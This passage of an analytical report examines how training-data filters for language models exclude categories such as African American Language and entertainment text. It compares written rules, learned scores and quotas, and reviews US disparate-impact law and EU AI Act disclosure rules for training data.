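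Conversely, an overall figure can look fair even though some of the decisions behind it are unfair. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited how Barcelona's public employment agency selected candidates for employers between 2017 and 2022. The agency's analysts searched for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, reviewed the profiles it returned and sent shortlists to employers. The data covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy.

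Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply that women were hired at about 0.93 times the rate of men. An audit that compared only these shares would have missed the larger gap in shortlisting rates.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
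| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did about as well as men for low-paid and part-time jobs but worse for better-paid and full-time ones. In real estate and architecture, they made up 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. The reassuring hiring figure may also be less reliable, since the agency doesn't systematically collect data on what happens after it sends a shortlist.

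The audit couldn't establish what caused these gaps. Nobody recorded which profiles TalentClue left out of its results, which search terms the analysts typed or why they rejected particular people. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience, so differences in qualifications could explain some of the gaps. If the agency had kept a sample of the profiles that each search left out, Galdón-Clavell could at least have compared the platform's choices with the analysts'.

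Some groups were too small to measure well. The agency shortlisted non-binary candidates in about ten of their 285 pairings (3.5%), compared with 11.9% for men. One person can appear in many pairings, so those 285 may represent far fewer people. Galdón-Clavell treats this result as indicative only.

People aged 55 and over didn't appear in the data, although they made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. They may never have registered, the agency may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed them while cleaning the data. A group with no records has no retention rate, so Galdón-Clavell could notice its absence only by comparing the agency's data with an outside survey. The equivalent in training data would be websites that the crawler never visited.

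An audit's findings also depend on its date. The difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, so audits in those two years would have reached quite different conclusions. Developers also change their filters from one model to the next, so an audit of an old filter may not apply to its replacement.

### Categories nobody thought to label

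An auditor can calculate a retention ratio only for a category that somebody has labelled. For unlabelled categories, the auditor can use software to group the rejected texts by similarity and look at what each group contains. But such groups mostly reflect topic, and Wettig and colleagues found that using 576 groups instead of 24 hardly changed this. The method would therefore probably find excluded texts about a hobby more easily than excluded texts in a dialect, which would be scattered across many topics.

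A language model can also suggest categories, as in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, but only if it sees examples of them. If 0.18% of documents are in a dialect, a random sample of 30 has about a 5% chance of including even one. Similarly, people who read rejected documents would need to read about 300 random ones for a 95% chance of seeing a kind of text that makes up 1% of the rejects, and about 1,700 for one that makes up 0.18%. They would also have to recognise it as a category.

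An audit can also miss losses that appear only in combinations of categories. In Barcelona, women aged 16 to 25 were shortlisted at 0.94 times the rate of men their age, but for women aged 46 to 55 the ratio was 0.77. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Combining WebOrganizer's topics and formats with just two dialects would give 1,152 groups, so a sample of 1,000 documents would contain fewer than one per group on average.

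### What outsiders can infer

Outsiders can carry out most of this procedure if the developer has published the filter and the unfiltered text is available. This is how researchers measured the effects of FineWeb-Edu's classifier. If the corpus and filters are private, outsiders have to look for traces of the training data in whatever the developer releases.

One such trace is the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Developers often publish it even for closed models, so that customers can estimate costs. They usually build it by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair in some training text into one token. The order of the merges therefore shows which pairs were most common. In the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, which suggests that the text contained a lot of computer code.

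Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned this record into estimates of each category's share. Here is an invented example with two categories. One pair of characters occurs 10 times per thousand in English and 2 times in code, and another occurs 3 times in English and 12 times in code. If the tokenizer merged the first pair before the second, the first must have been at least as common overall. With α as English's share of the text,

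10α + 2(1 − α) ≥ 3α + 12(1 − α)

which means that α is at least 10/17, or about 59%. Every merge gives more inequalities like this one, and a computer finds the proportions that violate them least.

The method estimates that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, compared with about 3% for GPT-3.5's. In tests on known mixtures of ten languages, its typical error was around 0.015 percentage points. The error rose to about 1.7 points when the researchers' sample texts came from Wikipedia but the tokenizer had been trained on general web pages.

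A tokenizer's training text may also differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of LLaMA's training data, but Hayase and colleagues estimate that they made up 23.1% of the tokenizer's. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture. Even an accurate estimate would probably reveal little about AAL, because the dialect shares most of its common letter sequences with Mainstream English.

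Newer methods extract more detail from tokenizers. In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) use each token's position in the vocabulary to estimate how common it was in a hidden corpus. Their average error was about 3% at best but over 30% in some tests with a poorly matched reference corpus. An outsider might use this method to estimate how common a dialect's typical words were, if the tokenizer stores each one as a single token. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) uses rare vocabulary entries to infer whether a tokenizer was trained on a particular dataset.

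Other researchers work from the model itself. *WARP* (2026) estimates the mixture of subjects used in fine-tuning (extra training on a smaller dataset) from a model's parameters, so it works only when those parameters are public. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) needs only text that the model generates. It prompts the model neutrally, sorts the output into categories with a classifier, and corrects for the classifier's known mistakes. The correction extends the calculation for wrongly labelled dialect documents to many categories at once. For the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, the estimate overlapped with the published mixture by 95%.

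Even when the overlap is high, estimates for small categories can be far off. For Olmo 3, the overlap was 86%, but the method estimated Wikipedia's share at 8.3% when the actual share was 0.04%. Luo and colleagues also warn that chatbot training can change what a model writes, which would make the estimates less reliable for most commercial models.

The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) suggests that inferring data mixtures could help researchers check closed models for bias. But these methods estimate what was in the training data, and calculating a retention rate also requires knowing how much of the category existed before filtering. A low share of AAL could mean that a filter removed it or that the developer collected little to begin with.

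LLaMA's training data included both C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl, and other Common Crawl text. When Luo and colleagues had the method estimate the two shares separately, its overlap fell from 95% to 42%, because the classifier had trouble telling filtered web text from unfiltered. An outsider using this method could probably tell that a model had been trained on a lot of web text, but not which kinds of web page a filter had removed.

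## When should an exclusion be written down as a rule?

When an audit shows that a filter removes most of a category, the developer has to decide whether to keep relying on the filter's score, write a rule for that category or do both.

### What a rule offers

Writing an exclusion down as a rule makes it easier to challenge. Anyone who reads "remove pages with fewer than 50 words" can point to a good page it would remove, and the developer can test the complaint by switching the rule off. Critics can also ask whoever chose the number 50 to explain it. If they object that FineWeb-Edu's learned classifier removes nearly all entertainment, its developers can truthfully reply that nobody decided to exclude it.

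In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired a set of rules in this way. They started with 39.1 billion web documents, of which the usual Gopher-style rules would have kept only 32.6%. They checked each rule on a sample of pages, partly with a language model and partly by hand, then dropped five rules and loosened three. They lowered the minimum length of a page from 50 words to just over 25, and the minimum share of letters from 80% to 26%, which spares pages full of formulas. They also exempted pages about mathematics, science and code from the rules. The revised set kept 87.3% of the documents.

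The repair also shows how severe ordinary rules can be, since the old set removed two-thirds of the documents and the new one about an eighth. It relies on a learned classifier as well as rules to identify maths pages, so a maths page misclassified as a shopping page still has to pass the old rules.

### What a score offers

A score can use context. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) argues that rules can't examine meaning and that they skew the mix of text. C4's word list had both faults. It removed articles about same-sex marriage and let through insults with altered spellings.

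Learned filters can also catch things that no list's author thought of. In their June 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues ran three guardrails on 257,210 sentences that no pretraining filter had flagged. Each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe. One of the sentences advertised cannabis sweets by brand and strength. But learned filters also make unforeseeable mistakes. Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to examine it, although the sentence contains no listed word that would account for the flag.

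A classifier's score should be harder for spammers to game than a rule against certain words, because respelling a banned word is easier than imitating everything a classifier has learned. This advantage shrinks if the developer publishes the classifier, since spammers can then test draft pages on it until one passes. Rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style raised their FineWeb-Edu scores. None of these studies measured how well either kind of filter resists determined spammers.

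The best argument for scores is that they improve models. In the WebOrganizer experiments, written rules had already cleaned the text, but selecting pages with FineWeb-Edu still raised the average test score by 2.6 points, and DCLM-fasttext raised it by 3.5. Rules about word counts and symbols are unlikely to produce those gains, because nobody knows how to describe in words which pages improve a model most.

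Filtering by a learned score doesn't have to narrow the range of topics. After applying their rules, Li and colleagues used a model to score pages on writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and removed any page that did badly on one of the four. This cut 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. It removed pages about games and online communities more often than average, but the spread across 26 topics hardly changed. Filtering by educational value narrows the spread much more. FineWeb-Edu is as concentrated as a set of documents split evenly among about 13 topics, compared with about 22 for Common Crawl (both numbers are 2 raised to the reported entropy).

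### Do rules exclude less?

Stranisci and Hardmeier ran several kinds of filter over the same ordinary web text, so their results can be used to check whether a list, which removes only what it names, removes less than other filters. The table gives the share of mentions of people that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
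| Sexual-vocabulary list (C4's) | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Slur list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit-linked pages as reference | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The toxicity classifier removed about as little text as the slur list and less than the sexual-vocabulary list. The quality classifiers removed far more than any of these. The amount removed therefore seems to depend mostly on the filter's purpose, since a safety filter removes a small amount of bad text and a quality filter keeps only the best. The quality classifiers also removed text associated with men more often than text associated with women, while the sexual-vocabulary list did the opposite.

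These numbers make the lists look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers used the lists to drop only single sentences. When C4's developers used the same sexual-vocabulary list to drop whole pages, it removed 8% of documents.

A quality score is also a poor substitute for a safety filter. The classifier that used Reddit-linked pages kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that a list or toxicity classifier had flagged as harmful.

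The June 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues covers more groups. They ran two word lists, two classifiers and three guardrails on sentences from about 100,000 web documents. HateBERT is a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, and MD-Judge is a guardrail released with a safety benchmark. For each group, the table shows the percentage of sentences mentioning it that each system flagged.

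| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central America |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual-vocabulary list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Slur list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
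| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

The sexual-vocabulary list has some of the largest gaps between groups in the table, so writing a filter down doesn't make it even-handed. The slur list flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, apparently because it contains few words associated with transgender people. Dolma's classifier flagged transgender and cisgender mentions at similar rates and flagged few Central American mentions. HateBERT did too, but it flagged almost nothing, so its results are little evidence that it is even-handed.

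The guardrails are learned systems, and their gaps resemble those of the sexual-vocabulary list. Their decisions also agreed with that list's more than with any other filter's, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 for two of the guardrails and 0.25 for Llama Guard. The guardrails may have learned to treat the same words as signs of danger. If so, replacing a list with a model could keep the list's bias in a form no one can read.

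These gaps could come partly from how the sentences were selected, since the set contains only those that at least one of the four pretraining filters had flagged. Suppose that, across the web, the list flags 2% of mentions of both transgender and cisgender people, while a classifier flags 1% of the transgender mentions and 2% of the cisgender ones, and the two filters never flag the same sentence. The list would then have flagged 67% of the transgender mentions in the set (2 ÷ 3) and 50% of the cisgender ones (2 ÷ 4), so it would look biased even though it flags both groups at the same rate across the web.

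The published rates don't quite fit the description of the set. For cisgender mentions, the four filters' rates add up to only 77.3%, so at least 22.7% of those sentences must have had no flag from any filter. The thresholds may have changed between selecting the sentences and calculating the rates.

Some groups are also small. The percentages for gender-nonconforming people, for instance, are consistent with a sample of 55 sentences. The finding about women is better supported than the others because the sexual-vocabulary list also excluded women more often in the earlier study, which used unselected text.

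### Writing down the purpose

The audit's two student readers would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged, in a sample weighted towards text on which the systems disagreed. Their reasons are more useful than these figures for deciding when to write a rule. In 41 notes on advertising for sex work, they argued that a sentence treated sex workers as commodities and should be removed, and in 22 they argued that removing one would make sex workers less visible. On political text, they wrote 17 notes about slanted framing and 54 about losing a viewpoint.

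More training data wouldn't settle such cases, because the students understood the sentences and disagreed about what matters. A classifier trained on their labels would turn the disagreement into a number, and nobody could tell which view the number reflected. In these cases, a developer should write down the decision and the reason for it, even if a model has to apply the decision.

*Olmo 3* describes a good example, the removal of private information from a collection of PDFs. A conference paper and a bank statement can both give a person's name and employer, but only the bank statement is a problem, and no list of words would reliably separate them. Its developers therefore wrote down a test of whether a type of document is meant for the public, and human annotators helped them decide which types fail. One language model checks a document's first page for sensitive details, a smaller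 one identifies the type of document, and written rules combine the results. This removed 4.9% of the documents that had reached that step.

A reader can object to that test, or to a detail such as its treatment of court records, without understanding either model. The models will still make mistakes that a reader can't find by reading the test, so the developer also needs to check samples of what they remove.

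### A quota with a score inside it

A developer can write down how much of each category to keep, even though nobody can write down the whole criterion for quality. Wettig and colleagues set a quota of tokens for each pair of topic and format, then filled it with that pair's highest-scoring pages. A football report is therefore ranked against other sports news instead of against encyclopedia articles.

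One model of about 1.4 billion parameters was trained for each method. An algorithm set the quotas to produce good results on MMLU and HellaSwag, so the last column averages the other seven tests.

| Selection method | All nine tests | HellaSwag | Seven tests not used for tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random pages | 51.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% |
| Quotas alone | 54.6% | 60.1% | 57.0% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.2% | 56.0% | 56.8% |
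| FineWeb-Edu within quotas | 56.2% | 62.5% | 58.4% |
| DCLM-fasttext | 55.1% | 59.0% | 57.6% |
| DCLM-fasttext within quotas | 56.1% | 63.1% | 58.3% |

Quotas alone did about as well as FineWeb-Edu, without scoring any page for quality. Adding quotas to FineWeb-Edu raised its average by two points, turned its weakness on HellaSwag into a strength, and changed its MMLU score by no more than 0.1 points. There was only one model per method, so differences of half a point may be noise. But quotas improved the average for both filters, and most of the improvement for FineWeb-Edu carried over to tests that the algorithm wasn't set up to optimize.

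But quotas can exclude as much material as scores do. The next table estimates how much of each category FineWeb-Edu kept with and without quotas, assuming the final data matched the planned proportions.

| Category | Kept by score alone | Kept by score within quotas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science and technology | 56% | 90% |
| Home and hobbies | 7% | 27% |
| Sports and fitness | 3% | 9% |
| Entertainment | 3% | 7% |
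| Education and jobs | 23% | 7% |
| Literature | 17% | 4% |
| Creative writing (a format) | 10% | 2% |

The quotas more than doubled the entertainment text and removed most of the literature that the score alone would have kept. A developer who judges data by MMLU and HellaSwag results has little reason to keep poems. The quota for user reviews was 0.0%. Quotas have an advantage over a score because they appear in a published table, so a critic can ask for more literature and the developer can change one entry. The score also matters less where the quota is high. If 90% of science pages are kept, even a low-scoring page is likely to be included.

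*Olmo 3* applies a similar idea to a much larger model, ranking material by quality within each topic and tuning each topic's share to test results. The tests that Chen and colleagues used to study the method cover mathematics, code and common-sense questions. If a topic helps with none of these, nothing protects its share of the data unless someone writes in a minimum.

Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models to choose the topic quotas and another 512 to choose the format quotas. Each set took about 360 hours on one high-end graphics processor, while training a single 1.4-billion-parameter model took 183 hours. This would be a trivial amount of computing for a developer of large models, but the researchers warn that quotas chosen with tiny models may not suit bigger ones.

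Quotas protect only the categories they are set for. If entertainment pages in African American Language (AAL) score half a standard deviation below other entertainment pages, with the same bell-curve spread, then about 2.9% of entertainment pages pass on the score alone, but 0.8% of the AAL ones do. With the quota, 6.6% and 2.2% pass. Nearly three times as much AAL text gets through, but an AAL page is still about a third as likely to pass as other entertainment pages.

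### Other repairs and their costs

A developer could set a minimum share for AAL itself, but the supply of AAL documents may be too small. If AAL makes up 0.18% of the available documents and the developer trains on 14.5% of the whole collection, keeping every AAL document would raise its share to about 1.2% (0.18 ÷ 0.145). To reach a minimum of 5%, the developer would have to use each document about four times. Olmo 3's developers avoided repeating any category more than about four to seven times, because repeated text soon stops helping. Keeping every document would also leave AAL with no quality filter. Dialect detectors are so often wrong about AAL that much of the reserved space would go to lists of search terms mislabeled as AAL.

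Another fix is to retrain the classifier on a more balanced reference corpus. In theory, a rare category needs few documents. If AAL makes up 0.18% of the web and the filter keeps text that is at least twice as common in the reference corpus as on the web, AAL needs to make up 0.36% of that corpus, or 360 documents in 100,000.

That calculation assumes a perfect classifier that treats all AAL pages alike. A real one may learn little from 360 examples, or may learn to recognise song lyrics instead of AAL, because all the examples are lyrics. Nait Saada and colleagues also found that strict filters can discard web text resembling the less typical parts of the filters' reference corpus, so adding a dialect to the corpus doesn't guarantee that similar pages survive. Wettig and colleagues similarly argue for quotas on the grounds that changing a reference corpus or a rating prompt is an imprecise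 way to get more of one kind of text.

Developers can also replace a single score with several. *Learning from the Best, Differently* argues that relying on one classifier limits variety and leaves models with uneven abilities. But if a page must pass every check, small losses compound, as they do across the stages of a pipeline.

Li and colleagues avoided strict cut-offs for their final selection. They sorted their documents into about 49,000 groups of similar texts and gave each document a diversity score, which is higher if its group is loosely packed and far from the others. The chance of selection then rises with

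0.6 × quality + 0.4 × diversity

This gives an unusual page some help even if nobody has named its category. Models of three billion parameters trained on the resulting corpus averaged 48.1% on ten tests, compared with 46.3% for DCLM's corpus and 44.3% for FineWeb-Edu. Breadth can't fully explain the higher score, because Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus was spread even more evenly across topics and scored 45.7%. The method also gives up the main benefit of quotas, because nobody can object to the treatment of group 31,407 without first working out what is in it.

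If a filter has clearly removed too much of one category, the developer can collect more of it separately. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that common quality scorers miss a lot of code in web text, and that models trained on their selections do worse at code. Adding code from another source, chosen for variety, gave the best overall results but only partly made up for the weakness in code. Developers can do this for code because plenty of it is available elsewhere, which isn't true of everyday AAL.

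### When more inclusion makes things worse

All these repairs assume that adding more of a category's text to the corpus is an improvement. For AAL, that depends on which text is restored. Deas and colleagues found that nearly 15% of the AAL documents in C4 overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics when the word list wasn't applied, and 12% when it was. In the filtered version, most of the texts that AAL-speaking reviewers thought were not by native speakers didn't seem to be written by humans. One text was in Hawaiian Creole, which shares some features with AAL. A model trained on more of this material might produce AAL more readily, but as a caricature.

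Removing C4's word list would increase the number of AAL documents by 59%, but it would also raise the share that the reviewers found inappropriate. Natural conversation would be much better training material, but the transcripts used to test filters contain only about 700,000 words, while training sets contain trillions. Deas and colleagues recommend involving AAL speakers in choosing sources, especially for medical and legal systems, and adding dialects to the tests that developers use to compare filters. A method that tunes quotas to test scores would then be more likely to keep AAL.

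Some people would also prefer to be left out, and only a rule can make exclusion depend on that preference. A quality score that drops someone's blog doesn't take the writer's wishes into account, and neither does a repair that restores it. Site owners can set such a rule in robots.txt. The crawler that collected PDFs for Olmo 3 obeyed robots.txt, identified itself by name and didn't bypass paywalls. But only whoever runs a site controls its robots.txt, so people can't use it to withdraw what they've posted on a forum or social network, or words of theirs that someone else has copied.

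## What must developers disclose about what they filter out?

US discrimination law makes a distinction similar to the one between named and unnamed exclusion. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral criterion that disadvantages one group. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact as a form of discrimination in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required workers to have a high-school education or pass an intelligence test. Lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because the requirements disproportionately kept out Black workers and had no significant connection to job performance.

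Anyone could read Duke Power's two requirements, and neither mentioned race, but they excluded Black applicants disproportionately. C4's word list and FineWeb-Edu's score similarly exclude a disproportionate share of text in African American Language (AAL), although people can read only the list.

*Griggs* interpreted Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment and so doesn't protect a blogger whose pages a filter removes. Title VII could apply to a developer that tests raters before hiring them as employees, but it generally doesn't cover independent contractors. It also applies to employers that use AI to choose staff. A lawyer told SHRM, an association for human-resources staff, that plaintiffs in those cases will generally focus on the employer rather than the tool's developer.

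A disparate-impact case has three steps, which also work as a way of arguing about a filter:

1. The person complaining shows that a particular practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity.

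Entertainment isn't a protected group, but researchers have published enough about FineWeb-Edu to try the argument on it. Comparing the text before and after filtering shows that the filter removes nearly all entertainment. The developer would answer that the filter raises average test scores by 2.6 points. A critic could then reply that applying the same score within topic quotas kept more than twice as much entertainment and raised the average by another two points. Studies of AAL have mostly stopped at the first step, showing what the filter removes.

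### The four-fifths rule

Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the guidelines, a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). If an employer hires 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, the ratio is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75, which is below 0.8.

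The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but chance could easily produce it. If it hires 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, but chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Agencies can still treat the second case as adverse impact if the difference also matters in practice.

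C4's word list would fail this test for two of the dialect categories that Dodge and colleagues measured. It kept text in AAL at 0.62 times the rate for Mainstream English, and text in Hispanic-aligned English at 0.72 times that rate.

The rule is much less useful for filters that remove little. When Stranisci and Hardmeier used the same list to drop single sentences, it removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 1.6% of mentions of men of post-colonial origin. The first rate is 2.6 times the second, yet the ratio of the surviving shares is 95.8 ÷ 98.4 = 0.97. This filter would fail the test only if it removed more than a fifth of a group's mentions. Comparing removal rates would be more informative for a toxicity filter.

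Under the guidelines, agencies usually examine the separate stages of a selection process only if the overall result shows adverse impact. Applied to a data pipeline, this approach would detect small losses that add up across stages, but it could miss a loss at one stage that another offsets. For example, a language detector with a ratio of 0.7 followed by a quality filter with a ratio of 1.35 gives a combined ratio of about 0.95. The people whose pages remain may be quite different from those whose pages the detector removed.

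Employers must also keep records that show each procedure's effect by race, sex and ethnic group. If there are many applicants, the records can cover a representative sample, provided it is large enough. If an employer has no such data and employs unusually few people from a group, the agencies may infer that its selection process had an adverse impact. An equivalent rule for training data would require developers to keep a sample of rejected documents, and would let regulators draw a similar inference if they didn't.

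### US policy since 2025

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. In April 2025, an executive order told all agencies to make such enforcement a low priority, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Education Department rescinded its own rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has also dropped such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

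The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, gives the fullest legal argument for the change. The office concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of likely intent, and so push them to make decisions by race. On its reading, an employer has to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and disparate impact matters only as evidence of probable intentional discrimination. A developer would almost never be liable under that standard for an implicit exclusion by a quality score, since nobody intended the exclusion and the developer can point to better test results.

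The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. Developers who repair an implicit exclusion face a milder version of this problem, because to set a minimum share for AAL, they have to name AAL and select documents because of it. But the comparison with *Ricci* is limited, since they would be choosing texts rather than people, and many African Americans don't write in AAL.

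None of this has changed Title VII. The opinion doesn't bind the courts, and private plaintiffs can still sue. SHRM reports that New York and New Jersey have recently expanded disparate-impact liability, and that Illinois and Maryland have written it into statute.

The four-fifths rule may not remain federal guidance much longer. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a plan to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The EEOC has sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. A separate proposal would end the record-keeping duty. Auditors can still use 0.8 as a rough threshold if the rescission takes effect, because it has always been a rule of thumb.

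### What the EU asks for

The EU's AI Act requires more disclosure about training data. It applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models such as GPT or Claude that can do many kinds of task. Its requirements differ by audience:

| Document | Who may see it | What it covers about filtering | Would it reveal a retention ratio? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Cleaning and filtering methods, how the provider selected data, methods for detecting bias | Only if the provider had calculated one and chose to include it |
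| Information for companies that build on the model (Annex XII) | Those companies | Where the data came from and how the provider curated it | Probably not |
| Summary of training content | Everyone | Main datasets and websites, rough size, removal of illegal content | No |

The list in *Annex XI*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, comes closest to covering what an audit would examine. It includes "methods to detect identifiable biases", where applicable, but a provider could describe its method without giving the results. For example, it could say that it ran a dialect detector over its corpus without reporting that the filter had kept 3% of one dialect and 15% of everything else. The Annex also requires the reasons behind key design choices and a description of what the model is designed to optimise, so an official could at least learn that a developer had chosen its filter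 by MMLU scores. Annex XII, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, mentions curation but not the detection of bias.

Providers can record both sets of information on the *Model Documentation Form*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission (2025) published. The form marks which items are for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. These companies receive their items without asking. Officials must request theirs and state a legal basis and purpose, and national authorities must do so through the AI Office. Researchers and the people whose writing a filter removed can't see the form unless the provider publishes it.

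The public summary has broader aims. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says the summary may help other companies assess the data's diversity and help researchers evaluate a model's limitations. But the Commission promises to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data", and the template leaves out most of what either group would need.

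Providers report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more. Corpora of 2 billion and 9 trillion tokens therefore get the same tick. The figure describes the data after filtering, with no earlier figure to compare it with, so readers can't tell how much was removed. Providers don't have to give the exact mix of sources. They describe regional or demographic characteristics only where the information is relevant, practicable and readily available, so a provider that never measured AAL in its data has nothing to report about it.

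The template covers blocklists, keywords and classifiers only when they are used to remove illegal content. It expressly leaves out selection meant to make the model more capable, so it doesn't cover quality scores. C4's word list mostly wouldn't be covered either, because offensive words are usually legal.

Readers could learn more from two other parts of the template. Providers must name each public dataset they used that makes up more than 3% of their public data of the same type. If a developer trained on C4 or FineWeb-Edu, a reader could look up the filter and the published measurements of what it removes. A developer that used only part of a dataset must also give its "general approach" to selecting that part. A developer that filtered Common Crawl with a private classifier might therefore have to mention the classifier, but not its reference corpus or cut-off.

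Providers that run their own crawlers must also list the top 10% of the web domains they used, ranked by the amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A site might be missing from the list because it is small, rather than because a filter removed it.

The summary also covers data from human raters, but the template requires only a narrative description. It has no question about how the provider chose the raters, how many it dropped or how much weight it gave each one.

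The duty to publish a summary began in August 2025, and the AI Office could enforce it from August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market in August 2025. A provider that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. Those duties are separate from the ones for general-purpose models. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the amendments in the text of the Act.

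### What developers publish

Some developers publish far more than the EU requires, while others publish little about filtering. The table compares the Allen Institute's report on Olmo 3 with two system cards, which companies release to describe a new model and its safety tests. Both cards date from 2025, and later ones may differ.

| | Olmo 3 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
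| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written rules | Listed in order | Not listed | Rules for the web crawler, but not for filtering text |
| Classifiers | Quality classifier described, with its reference corpus | Safety classifiers mentioned | "Classification" mentioned |
| Cut-offs | An example drops the bottom 40% of documents | None | None |
| Rejected data | Number of documents before and after the main steps | None | None |
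| Choice of raters | Preference data comes mostly from language models | Not explained | Workers come from outside platforms; no selection criteria |

Olmo 3's report describes its filtering in enough detail for readers to object to a particular rule or reference corpus. Both system cards disclose that the companies filtered their data, and OpenAI's adds that it tried to remove personal information and sexual content involving children, explicit exclusions that few people would oppose. Readers can't tell from either card what else the filters removed.

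Even the Olmo 3 report doesn't give a retention rate for AAL. Outsiders had to measure such rates for C4 and FineWeb-Edu themselves, which they could do because both are open.

How much a developer discloses about its raters doesn't depend much on how open it is in general. OpenAI described how it chose InstructGPT's raters, and Nvidia described how it discarded ratings for HelpSteer2, but neither disclosure shows which groups lost influence.

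### Reasons for secrecy

OpenAI cited competition and safety when it left the details of training data out of its 2023 report on GPT-4. The competition argument is stronger for some disclosures than for others. Most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit seems to come from its mix of topics and formats, so a full table of retention rates for a similar filter could give a rival much of what a company had paid to find out. But a rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model from a single ratio for AAL. The argument is also weaker now that Reflection, which also has competitors, has published detailed accounts of its filtering.

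Developers can also argue that publishing a filter helps spammers game it. This is a good reason to withhold the classifier, but knowing what share of rural newspapers it removed wouldn't help spammers much. A developer could give the classifier to an auditor in confidence and publish only the results.

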